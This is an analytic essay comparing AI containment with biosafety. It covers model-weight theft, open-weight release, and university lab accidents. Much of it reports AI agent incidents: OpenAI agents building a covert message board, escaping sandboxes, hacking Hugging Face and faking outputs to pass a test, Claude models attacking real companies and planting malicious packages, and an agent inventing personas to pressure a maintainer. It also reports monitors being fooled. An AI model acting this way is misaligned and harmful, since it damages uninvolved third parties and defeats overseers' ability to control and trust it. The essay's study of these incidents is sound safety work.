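Most of the powder in the example never gets into the air, but a file can be transferred in full. The weights of Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. A connection of one gigabit per second could send that much in a little over three hours. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer can't discover a theft by checking for missing files, as a nuclear facility can by weighing its stock.

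The respirable fraction has a rough counterpart in whether the person who receives a file can use it. A 1.4-terabyte model needs far more memory than a home computer has, but other companies will host openly released models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated network, allowing each attempt 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt at the developers' advertised prices would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both leading Chinese open-weight models. Someone who had stolen secret weights could hardly use a public hosting service and would need to own or rent suitable machines, which would stop many amateurs but few governments.

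The leak path factor is the best match, because developers can put barriers around their weights. When Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, it began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Here, unusually, a model's size helps the defender. At one megabit per second, copying out a 1.4-terabyte file would take about 130 days, which gives security staff time to notice, though a thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the file.

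Even here the comparison is imperfect, because filters reduce the size of each release, while security reduces only the number of thefts. A leak path factor of 0.1 means that a tenth of the fine powder escapes in every such fire. If a security system stops nine thefts in ten, the thief who succeeds still takes the entire model.

Frontier AI also has no equivalent of a laboratory's site fence. Anyone who obtains a model's weights has the same model, however far they are from the data centre, and can use it against targets anywhere with an internet connection.

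### Theft

A model's abilities can spread beyond its developer in three ways that call for different defences: someone steals the weights, the developer publishes them, or the developer keeps them and lets customers use the model through an online service.

Theft has the most detailed literature. RAND's 2024 report on the subject, written with the security company Irregular, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels. Each level should withstand a more capable attacker, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out:

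| Security level | Attacker it should withstand | Approximate scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group, or an employee with inside access | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (an insider needs far less) |
| 4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
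| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These levels look like biosafety levels, but they grade the attacker rather than the model's danger. Someone still has to decide which level each model needs, and that decision has all the problems of grading a model's abilities.

Developers do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk for the research organization FAR.AI, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving firmly into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of level 4. That is one person's estimate and may be out of date, but it is consistent with RAND's judgement that nobody can yet secure weights against the most capable states. Anthropic cited that judgement when it gave up its upper tiers. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati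 and colleagues published a first version of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. A standard should help, since some of the work, such as building secure facilities, takes years, but much remains to be done before anyone has a level-5 data centre.

Companies have a commercial incentive to protect their model weights because they cost a great deal to produce. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study based partly on 17 interviews, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) doubted that this incentive is enough. Security slows development, and a company that thinks its rivals are cutting corners has less reason to accept the delay. The leading companies had no shared standard, and their published frameworks differed on when to strengthen security and which controls to add. A stolen model could also harm society far more than it harms the company, so even a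 company that protects its own interests may spend too little on security.

The nuclear formula is of little use here because it describes accidents. A fire behaves much the same way each time, so researchers can measure what it does to powder. But an attacker who finds one route blocked will try another, and one with a billion dollars can try many. Nuclear facilities also protect against theft, with armed guards and strict accounting for material, but they do not calculate a thief's chances by multiplying fractions from a handbook.

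Securing the weights also leaves the know-how that produced them exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned a year's worth of these improvements could therefore reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power. Developers can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is in documents, code and people's heads, and some of it is simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much at conferences. Stolen know-how is less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model.

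Biology has a similar problem, because a level-4 laboratory can contain a virus but not the virus's published genome. In 2018 a Canadian group published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. But turning a genome into a live virus takes considerable skill, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can load a model's weights.

### Open release

Some developers publish their models' weights. AISI points out that this benefits users, who can run a model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change, and outside researchers, who can do safety research that requires the weights. Publishing the weights also permanently removes most of the developer's control, because users can strip out the safeguards, make copies and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

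Limited distribution is hard to maintain, as Meta found in 2023. The company offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on a public message board. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the copies already on people's computers.

The best open-weight models have so far been weaker than the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. To measure this gap in hacking ability, AISI gave models 70 tasks, ranging from novice to expert difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this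 test as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

An AI ability can become available to download within months of first appearing. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on the same network. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it succeeded in one attempt out of ten. Moonshot then released the weights for anyone to run on their own infrastructure. Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models, which completed the attack six or seven times in ten. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs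 web pages in Chrome, the best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

Closed models have since improved too. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title broke into it in every run they completed, though AISI had turned off their safeguards against hacking.

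Estimates of how far open-weight models lag vary with the method, but all of those cited here are under a year. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index of general ability. Another Epoch analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking alone. On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, because developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not.

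This limits what any one company can achieve by guarding its weights. If the lag persists, a closed model's dangerous abilities will be available without safeguards some months later, even if nobody steals its weights. AISI warns that open models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in hacking ability than they took to match earlier models. It still treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

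That is a reasonable plan for software, where a company can install a fix overnight, although many don't. It is much weaker for biological weapons. Four months is too short to protect people from a pathogen, because a vaccine takes time to make and distribute even when scientists already know how. A release that would be tolerable for a model good at hacking could be a serious mistake for one equally good at virology.

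### Access through a company's service

A developer that sells access to a model but keeps the weights retains a good deal of control. It can monitor for misuse, screen requests and answers, ban users, fix a safeguard after someone gets around it, and withdraw the model. This is a little like a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves that lets a technician handle plutonium without taking it out. Of the laboratory practices for containing a hazard, the glovebox carries over best to AI.

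These controls protect people only if the developer uses them. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot had not yet released the weights, but the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Better-protected services also have gaps. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off.

The service also cannot take back what it has already provided. If a user obtains working attack code on Monday, banning them on Tuesday does not remove it from their computer. The ban does stop them from getting more help from the service, which matters if the project needs weeks of help. Someone with their own copy of an open-weight model can keep getting help for as long as they keep it running.

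All this assumes that the hazard is a person outside the company who wants to misuse the model. In 2026, AI agents also got out of test environments on their own, and screening customers does not prevent that.

### Do laboratory hazards really stay in place?

The comparison so far has been with radioactive powder, which is unusually easy to contain. Pathogens are harder to describe as a local hazard because they have escaped from laboratories many times.

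In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably reached her through a service duct, but that explanation did not hold up in court and nobody has established the route. Parker was the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her mother also caught the disease and recovered. Health officials traced, vaccinated and quarantined their contacts, and the virus spread no further.

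In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright, also in England, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company both worked with it, and infected cattle a few miles away. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old, poorly maintained drains during heavy rain, and that vehicles from building work had carried contaminated mud off the site. The disease reached eight farms and other premises before a ban on moving livestock and the slaughter of exposed animals stopped it.

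The largest of these outbreaks came from a factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou that made a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that causes fever and joint pain in people. For several weeks in the summer of 2019, the factory used expired disinfectant to treat its waste gas. The exhaust carried live bacteria downwind, first to a veterinary research institute and then across part of the city. More than 10,000 people eventually tested positive. Because the source was an industrial plant, the outbreak is weak evidence of how carefully research laboratories work, but it shows how far a microbe can travel when a routine step fails.

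In a review for *The Lancet Microbe*, Blacksell and colleagues (2024) searched published papers and news reports from 2000 to 2021 for such events worldwide. They found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. The infections involved 51 different pathogens, but one type of *Salmonella* caused half of them. The true numbers are certainly higher, because the review could count only publicly reported incidents and no worldwide system requires laboratories to report them.

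One probable escape, the H1N1 influenza that appeared in 1977, did spread around the world. The virus was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, as if it had been kept frozen since then. Many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. The virus's descendants kept infecting people for about three decades.

The nuclear formula therefore fails for pathogens in much the same way as it does for weights. It assumes that the amount released cannot grow, but a virus replicates. Halving the stock in the freezer would have done little to protect the cattle near Pirbright, because a tiny amount of virus can start an outbreak. Only some laboratory hazards, then, are more local than AI. Radiation and toxic gas are mostly local, but a contagious virus stays local only until an infected person or animal leaves the area, after which distance gives limited protection.

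The outbreaks in Birmingham and Pirbright ended because the infections caused visible symptoms and officials had ways to stop them spreading. Lanzhou's ended mostly because brucellosis seldom passes from one person to another. A copied weights file, by contrast, causes no symptoms and needs no host. It can sit on a disk for years, and no official can be sure of having found the last copy. If containment fails, biosafety depends on doctors, vaccines and quarantine outside the laboratory. Nothing outside an AI company works as well against a model that has got out, although better computer security would help with some kinds of misuse.

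Model weights are in one respect easier to manage than a virus, because they do not spread by themselves and do no harm unless someone runs them. Running a large model takes expensive chips, so a government could in principle monitor or restrict the places that have enough of them. This is more practical for the largest models than for small ones, and each improvement in efficiency makes it harder.

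After Birmingham, laboratories in other countries destroyed their smallpox or handed it over, until only two officially kept it, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. This left far fewer places from which the virus could escape, because smallpox no longer existed in nature and, at the time, nobody could make it from scratch. AI developers could likewise agree to keep their most dangerous weights at a few well-guarded sites, but a company outside the agreement could train a comparable model within months and publish its weights.

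## Which AI hazards arise inside the laboratory?

An AI model can be dangerous before release, although people often treat release as the point where the danger begins because that is when strangers can first use the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's servers during a test, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model that carried out most of the break-in. Guarding a weights file protects against theft and careless publication, but not against what the model does while its developer is still training and testing it.

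### How a test at OpenAI reached Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The models ran as agents, using tools such as a command line to work through many steps on their own. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and most were supposed to have no contact with one another. OpenAI trained one model to collaborate and to be especially persistent, and that model later drove the break-in.

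Some of the training tasks were accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent on May 12 could not get a file it needed, so it used an internal software store, which many sandboxes shared, to leave a note asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some agents going online without permission.

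On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. They advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published alongside the technical report, leaves out this decision.

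The agents used the store so heavily that it failed late on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they had found and built a replacement. Replacing the store also erased the message board, as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders of this response were not aware of the board or its significance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

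Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents regained internet access, and later that day they set up a new message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used it over the following days, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might store answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control over parts of its computing system.

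Most of these agents already had an answer to submit because they had found a way to cheat. But they had read online that the test checked how an answer was obtained, so they kept looking for ways to make the cheating pass. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so this effort did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

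Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's research network, and a July 19 alert about that activity started the investigation. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events, because the safeguards on commercial AI services could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

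Most of this history comes from OpenAI. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. Greenblatt adds that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. Outsiders have therefore examined what the agents did that week, but not the decisions in May, June and early July that matter most for a comparison with laboratories. OpenAI's account of those decisions is easier to believe because it is unflattering, but nobody outside the company has checked whether it is complete.

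### What laboratory practice might have changed

Laboratories have rules for several of these situations. Any claim about what those rules would have changed is an inference from the timeline, because nobody can rerun the summer's events under them.

The first good opportunity to report the problem came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw the message board. If the team had been required to report it, as anyone who stops work at Berkeley Lab is, the staff on call on June 27 might have recognized a month-old pattern instead of judging one odd run on its own.

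An earlier report might also have changed the model. While the first message board existed, OpenAI was training the agents that rebuilt it. It later found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. Unlike a laboratory that ignores a leaking pipe, a developer that keeps training while its agents have an unauthorized way to communicate may get a model that has learned to use it.

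OpenAI accepts some of this. According to its technical report, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter account the same day the company wrote that they "should have". But anomalies are easier to recognize in a biology laboratory, where a torn glove is an obvious problem. The agents' notes were a few oddities in an enormous volume of activity, and OpenAI had to search millions of runs when it later looked for similar behaviour.

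The decision on June 27 is harder to defend, because the staff had found the message board and knew which test the activity came from. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Stopping the activity would have meant halting an evaluation run two weeks before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run on June 27 if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

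OpenAI departed furthest from laboratory practice when it restarted the tests on July 7. Berkeley's rules would have required it to assess the hazard first. OpenAI's responders had repaired the software, but the company gave the agents the same test again before it understood what the message board and the internet access implied about them. The molten salt accident of 2013 also followed a restart that nobody had properly reviewed.

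A fuller review on July 6 might well have missed the previously unknown flaw that agents used next. But reading the agents' reasoning would probably have shown that they were looking for flaws and telling one another about them. That would have been reason enough to keep the tests off or to disconnect the sandboxes from the store, as OpenAI did on July 20.

A restart may also require something like decontamination, because material that agents leave behind can remain after they are gone. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material from the earlier attacks in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

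Anthropic had done something closer to a laboratory restart that spring. Its training environments, the tasks and software in which a model learns, were multiplying faster than staff could check them, and some rewarded cheating or did not work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to the environments in April for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and required staff to re-certify each repaired one before using it again. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

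Laboratory practice also offers a precedent for working with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to attack anything. Similarly, when laser technicians need to bypass an interlock to align a beam, they compensate with other precautions, such as wearing protective eyewear and keeping everyone else out of the room.

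OpenAI relied mainly on the sandbox to compensate for the missing filters. It had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it did not run them on these tests. A monitor that only alerts staff would not have interfered with measuring the models' abilities. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be somewhat generous, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. Even so, of all the practices that might have helped after July 7, monitoring would have disrupted the test least.

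The last practice is to end tasks that cannot succeed. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700).

OpenAI could have removed those tasks before July 7, but a task that nobody has solved may still be solvable, and a test without such tasks cannot show when a model is much stronger. Limiting an agent's effort, or letting it report that it is stuck, would reduce some of the pressure to cheat while keeping the hard tasks. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognizing a broken task and stopping. Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm beforehand that each challenge can be solved in principle.

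An experiment by Anthropic supports this more strongly than the timeline does. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the trained model may behave differently on real computers.

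Laboratories offer little guidance on impossible tasks, because such tasks are seldom a safety problem there. An experiment that can't work wastes a chemist's time, whereas an AI system given an impossible task may try something riskier after each failure.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs. Staff stopped all cyber tests that day, and by the next day they had identified six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The earliest run dated from April. When Anthropic published its account on July 30, it had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

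The tests came from Irregular, the security company that worked with RAND on model theft. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs of this test, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but that did not make it stop.

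In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It published a longer assessment in September, and The Next Web's article about it, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, likewise stressed that no model had decided to break out. That is right about how the models got online, but by then Anthropic had changed its mind about their behaviour and regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

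In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen real systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model's behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

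The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, which the July search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, which is further reason to give agents a way to stop. Anthropic did not discover the incident until August.

US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its response suggested its systems would ever have caught the incidents it had reported in July. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic began looking for them only after OpenAI's announcement. Its monitoring had focused on the coding agents its staff used, and for most tests it had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

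AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge, using seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately left the agents' internet access open so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

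Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is less reliable than it looks, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

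AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert on July 28. It was not monitoring the test itself, and learned of the problem when its general security system flagged unusual traffic. Some instructions mistakenly made the challenge seem impossible to complete without going out of bounds. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so removing impossible tasks would not have prevented every violation.

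| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way round | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, searching old records | AISI's security team |
| Time from the first serious act against outsiders to the tester's discovery | Nine days | Up to about seven months | Three days |

AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. BELLA's safety envelope, which its physicists cannot exceed without a new review, is meant to prevent this sort of drift. A testing institute could adopt a similar rule, under which permission for internet access lapses whenever a clearly stronger model arrives. The institute could apply this rule without predicting exactly what the new model could do.

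None of these incidents involved a customer, but some of the models were already in use outside their developers, so not all of the incidents were strictly pre-release hazards. OpenAI's research model is the clearest pre-release case, because a safety rule that took effect at release would never have applied to it.

### When a developer's own staff use the model

Internal deployment is a second source of danger before release, because a model used by the company's staff often has access to real files and computing clusters. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company adds to its production software. A mistake or a deliberate act by such a model could affect the systems that train and monitor its successors.

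OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report its results only on the company's Slack. It instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox, where earlier models had given up.

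OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but others had already seen the method and used it in their own record-breaking entries. That did no harm and arguably some good, but if the result had been dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

The OpenAI model got around its restrictions while doing ordinary machine-learning research. This weakens Anthropic's reassurance that the misbehaviour it found in the July incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

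After this and other failures, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after this replay.

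This is close to Berkeley's procedure for restarting work. The check is weaker than testing a repaired valve, because an agent may behave differently each time someone replays a situation. Still, OpenAI had found out what went wrong before it restored access, a few weeks before July 20. The company therefore knew how to restart carefully, but around the same time it restarted its cyber tests less carefully, after a two-day repair.

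Developers now publish more about models the public cannot use. Anthropic's August risk report covers its monitoring of internal coding agents, and the company is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour. OpenAI plans to evaluate the alignment of models it uses only internally. It also requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning during training and testing if the model has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

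Outside review of AI developers still depends on what each developer agrees to, whereas a Berkeley physicist does not negotiate which weeks of an experiment the radiation committee may examine. For the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood received about 1,300 agent transcripts, nearly all from a single week. METR's broader agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

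### A reagent does not look for a way out

An AI agent may look for another route when it finds one blocked, as a determined thief would but a virus or a chemical would not. At OpenAI, agents found a new way out within about a day of the restart. Biosafety also deals with some active hazards, since laboratory animals try to escape, but those animals can't study a lock and leave notes for others.

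One argument for layers of protection assumes that barriers fail independently. If each of two barriers fails in one accident out of a hundred, both will then fail together in only one out of ten thousand. The argument is less convincing for AI agents that search for weaknesses, because they can keep trying the first barrier until it gives way and then start on the second. If the agents share a message board, only one of them needs to succeed at each step. Extra layers still help, because each takes time to defeat and gives a monitor another chance to notice, but multiplying the failure rates may greatly overstate the protection they give.

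Agents can also interfere with the evidence. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, contained false outputs that agents had produced deliberately. The ones investigators saw were crude trials, and they did not see any agent alter that week's master record. Anthropic found a subtler problem when it tried new monitors on its own incidents. One kind of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated, a kind of failure that a radiation detector does not have.

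Unlike plutonium, however, a model can be trained to stay within bounds. Some agents at OpenAI read the message board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and took no part. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

Newer models may behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is an improvement, but no safety committee would approve a biosafety cabinet that failed 30% of the time, so for now training can supplement containment but not replace it.

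Another difference is that the harm fell on people outside the company. In a tuberculosis laboratory, the technician who makes a mistake is often the first to breathe in the bacteria. The OpenAI staff who restarted the tests on July 7 were in no such danger, and the company reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. But Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers, and a software maintainer had to fend off fake personas. Neither had agreed to take part in a test or knew that one was running.

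## Who is harmed, and does that make researchers careful?

According to David Manheim, biologists accept safety rules because the rules protect them personally. If an AI model mostly harms people other than its developers, the developers lack one of biologists' main reasons for caution and might follow safety rules borrowed from biology labs less faithfully.

### How much care a share of the loss buys

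A simple model makes the argument exact. Suppose that an accident would cause a loss L and that, without precautions, its probability is p₀. Spending x on care lowers the probability to p₀e^(−kx), where k measures how well the spending works. Whoever decides how much to spend pays for all the care but bears only a share s of the loss. Their expected cost is

x + sLp₀e^(−kx)

Each extra dollar of care reduces the risk by less than the one before. An extra dollar saves the decision-maker ksL times the remaining probability, so spending is worthwhile until that probability falls to 1/(ksL). If 1/(ksL) is higher than p₀, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, so the decision-maker spends nothing and the probability stays at p₀.

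Suppose the loss is $100 million, the initial risk is 20%, and k is 1 per $1 million, so each million dollars removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

| Share of the loss borne | Spending on care | Remaining risk | Care plus average loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $3.0 million | 1% | $4.0 million |
| A tenth | $0.7 million | 10% | $10.7 million |
| A twentieth or less | Nothing | 20% | $20 million |

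Someone who bears a tenth of the loss spends $2.3 million less than someone who bears all of it. That saving raises the average loss by $9 million, most of which falls on other people.

The model assumes that one person decides, knows all these numbers, cares only about average costs and can pay their share. It also assumes that care changes how likely an accident is but not how bad it is. Nobody knows k or p₀ for an AI model, so the example shows the direction of the effect but does not measure what any company spends.

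In the model, danger alone may not make people careful, because they may underestimate it. Someone who bears the whole loss but thinks the initial risk is 2%, when it is really 20%, will spend $0.7 million and leave a 10% risk, just as a well-informed person would if they bore a tenth of the loss.

How careful decision-makers are depends on how much they themselves could lose, not on how much others could lose. If the total loss rises to $1 billion but the decision-maker can still lose only $10 million, they will still spend $0.7 million and leave a 10% risk, but the accident would be ten times as bad.

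Some people who build AI think it could kill everyone, including them, so they do have a personal reason to be careful. But that reason is about as strong as the one a chemist has when working alone with something explosive, even though far more than one life would be at stake.

Personal danger also gives workers more reason to take precautions that protect themselves, such as wearing a respirator, than precautions that mainly protect the neighbours, such as filtering the exhaust. In the Lanzhou outbreak, the treatment of waste gas leaving the factory failed.

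### Three university accidents

If personal danger were enough, chemists at universities would be well protected. Official and commissioned investigations of three serious accidents found otherwise.

On December 29, 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing about 53 millilitres of tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, into a 60-millilitre plastic syringe. She was not wearing a lab coat. The plunger came out, the spill set fire to her clothes, and she died 18 days later. In *Investigation Report*, written for California's workplace safety agency, Baudendistel (2009) concluded that nobody had properly trained her to handle the chemical. Her professor, Patrick Harran, said he had assumed that a senior researcher would show her how, but that researcher did not normally follow the manufacturer's instructions.

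Even an injury did not always change behaviour. In November 2007 another UCLA researcher, a graduate student, spilled alcohol near a flame and caught fire. He was not wearing a lab coat either, and he spent about a week in hospital. When Baudendistel interviewed him almost two years later, he was at a laboratory bench, again without a coat. He said most of his lab's work was not chemically hazardous, though it often involved open flames.

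The student injured at Texas Tech University in January 2010 was making a new explosive for research on detecting threats. According to the federal Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams but told only some of their students. None of the students investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. The injured student and a colleague set out to make about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. They had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed a larger batch would not either.

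Wearing goggles was a personal choice in that laboratory. The student took his off after breaking up some clumps in the material, which detonated when he went back to stir it once more. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. A few years earlier he had watched a professor hurriedly divide up 30 grams of explosive that another student had made by mistake.

Thea Ekins-Coward, the researcher hurt in an explosion at the University of Hawaii, had asked about the danger. She joined the laboratory in October 2015 to grow bacteria on hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. That month she sent her professor questions about explosive limits, whether she needed a flameproof coat, and whether the laboratory had written procedures. *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (Merlic, Ngai and colleagues, 2016), which the university commissioned,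 found no answers to her questions.

The laboratory then began mixing the gases in a 50-litre tank, although its instructions restricted it to dry air. Ekins-Coward told her professor that touching the tank gave her electric shocks. On March 15, 2016, gas ignited inside a smaller vessel when she pressed the button on its pressure gauge. The professor advised her not to use that vessel again, but work with the large tank continued. The next day, she pressed the button on the large tank's gauge, which was the same model, and lost her arm in the explosion.

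Her exposure at least gave her warnings, since she felt the shocks and heard the gas ignite. AI staff may get no such warning if the harm happens on someone else's computers, as it did at Hugging Face.

These accidents do not prove that personal danger has no effect, because investigators study laboratories where something has gone wrong and seldom hear about accidents that chemists avoided out of fear. Better statistics would help, but Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, found no annual count of accidents in academic laboratories.

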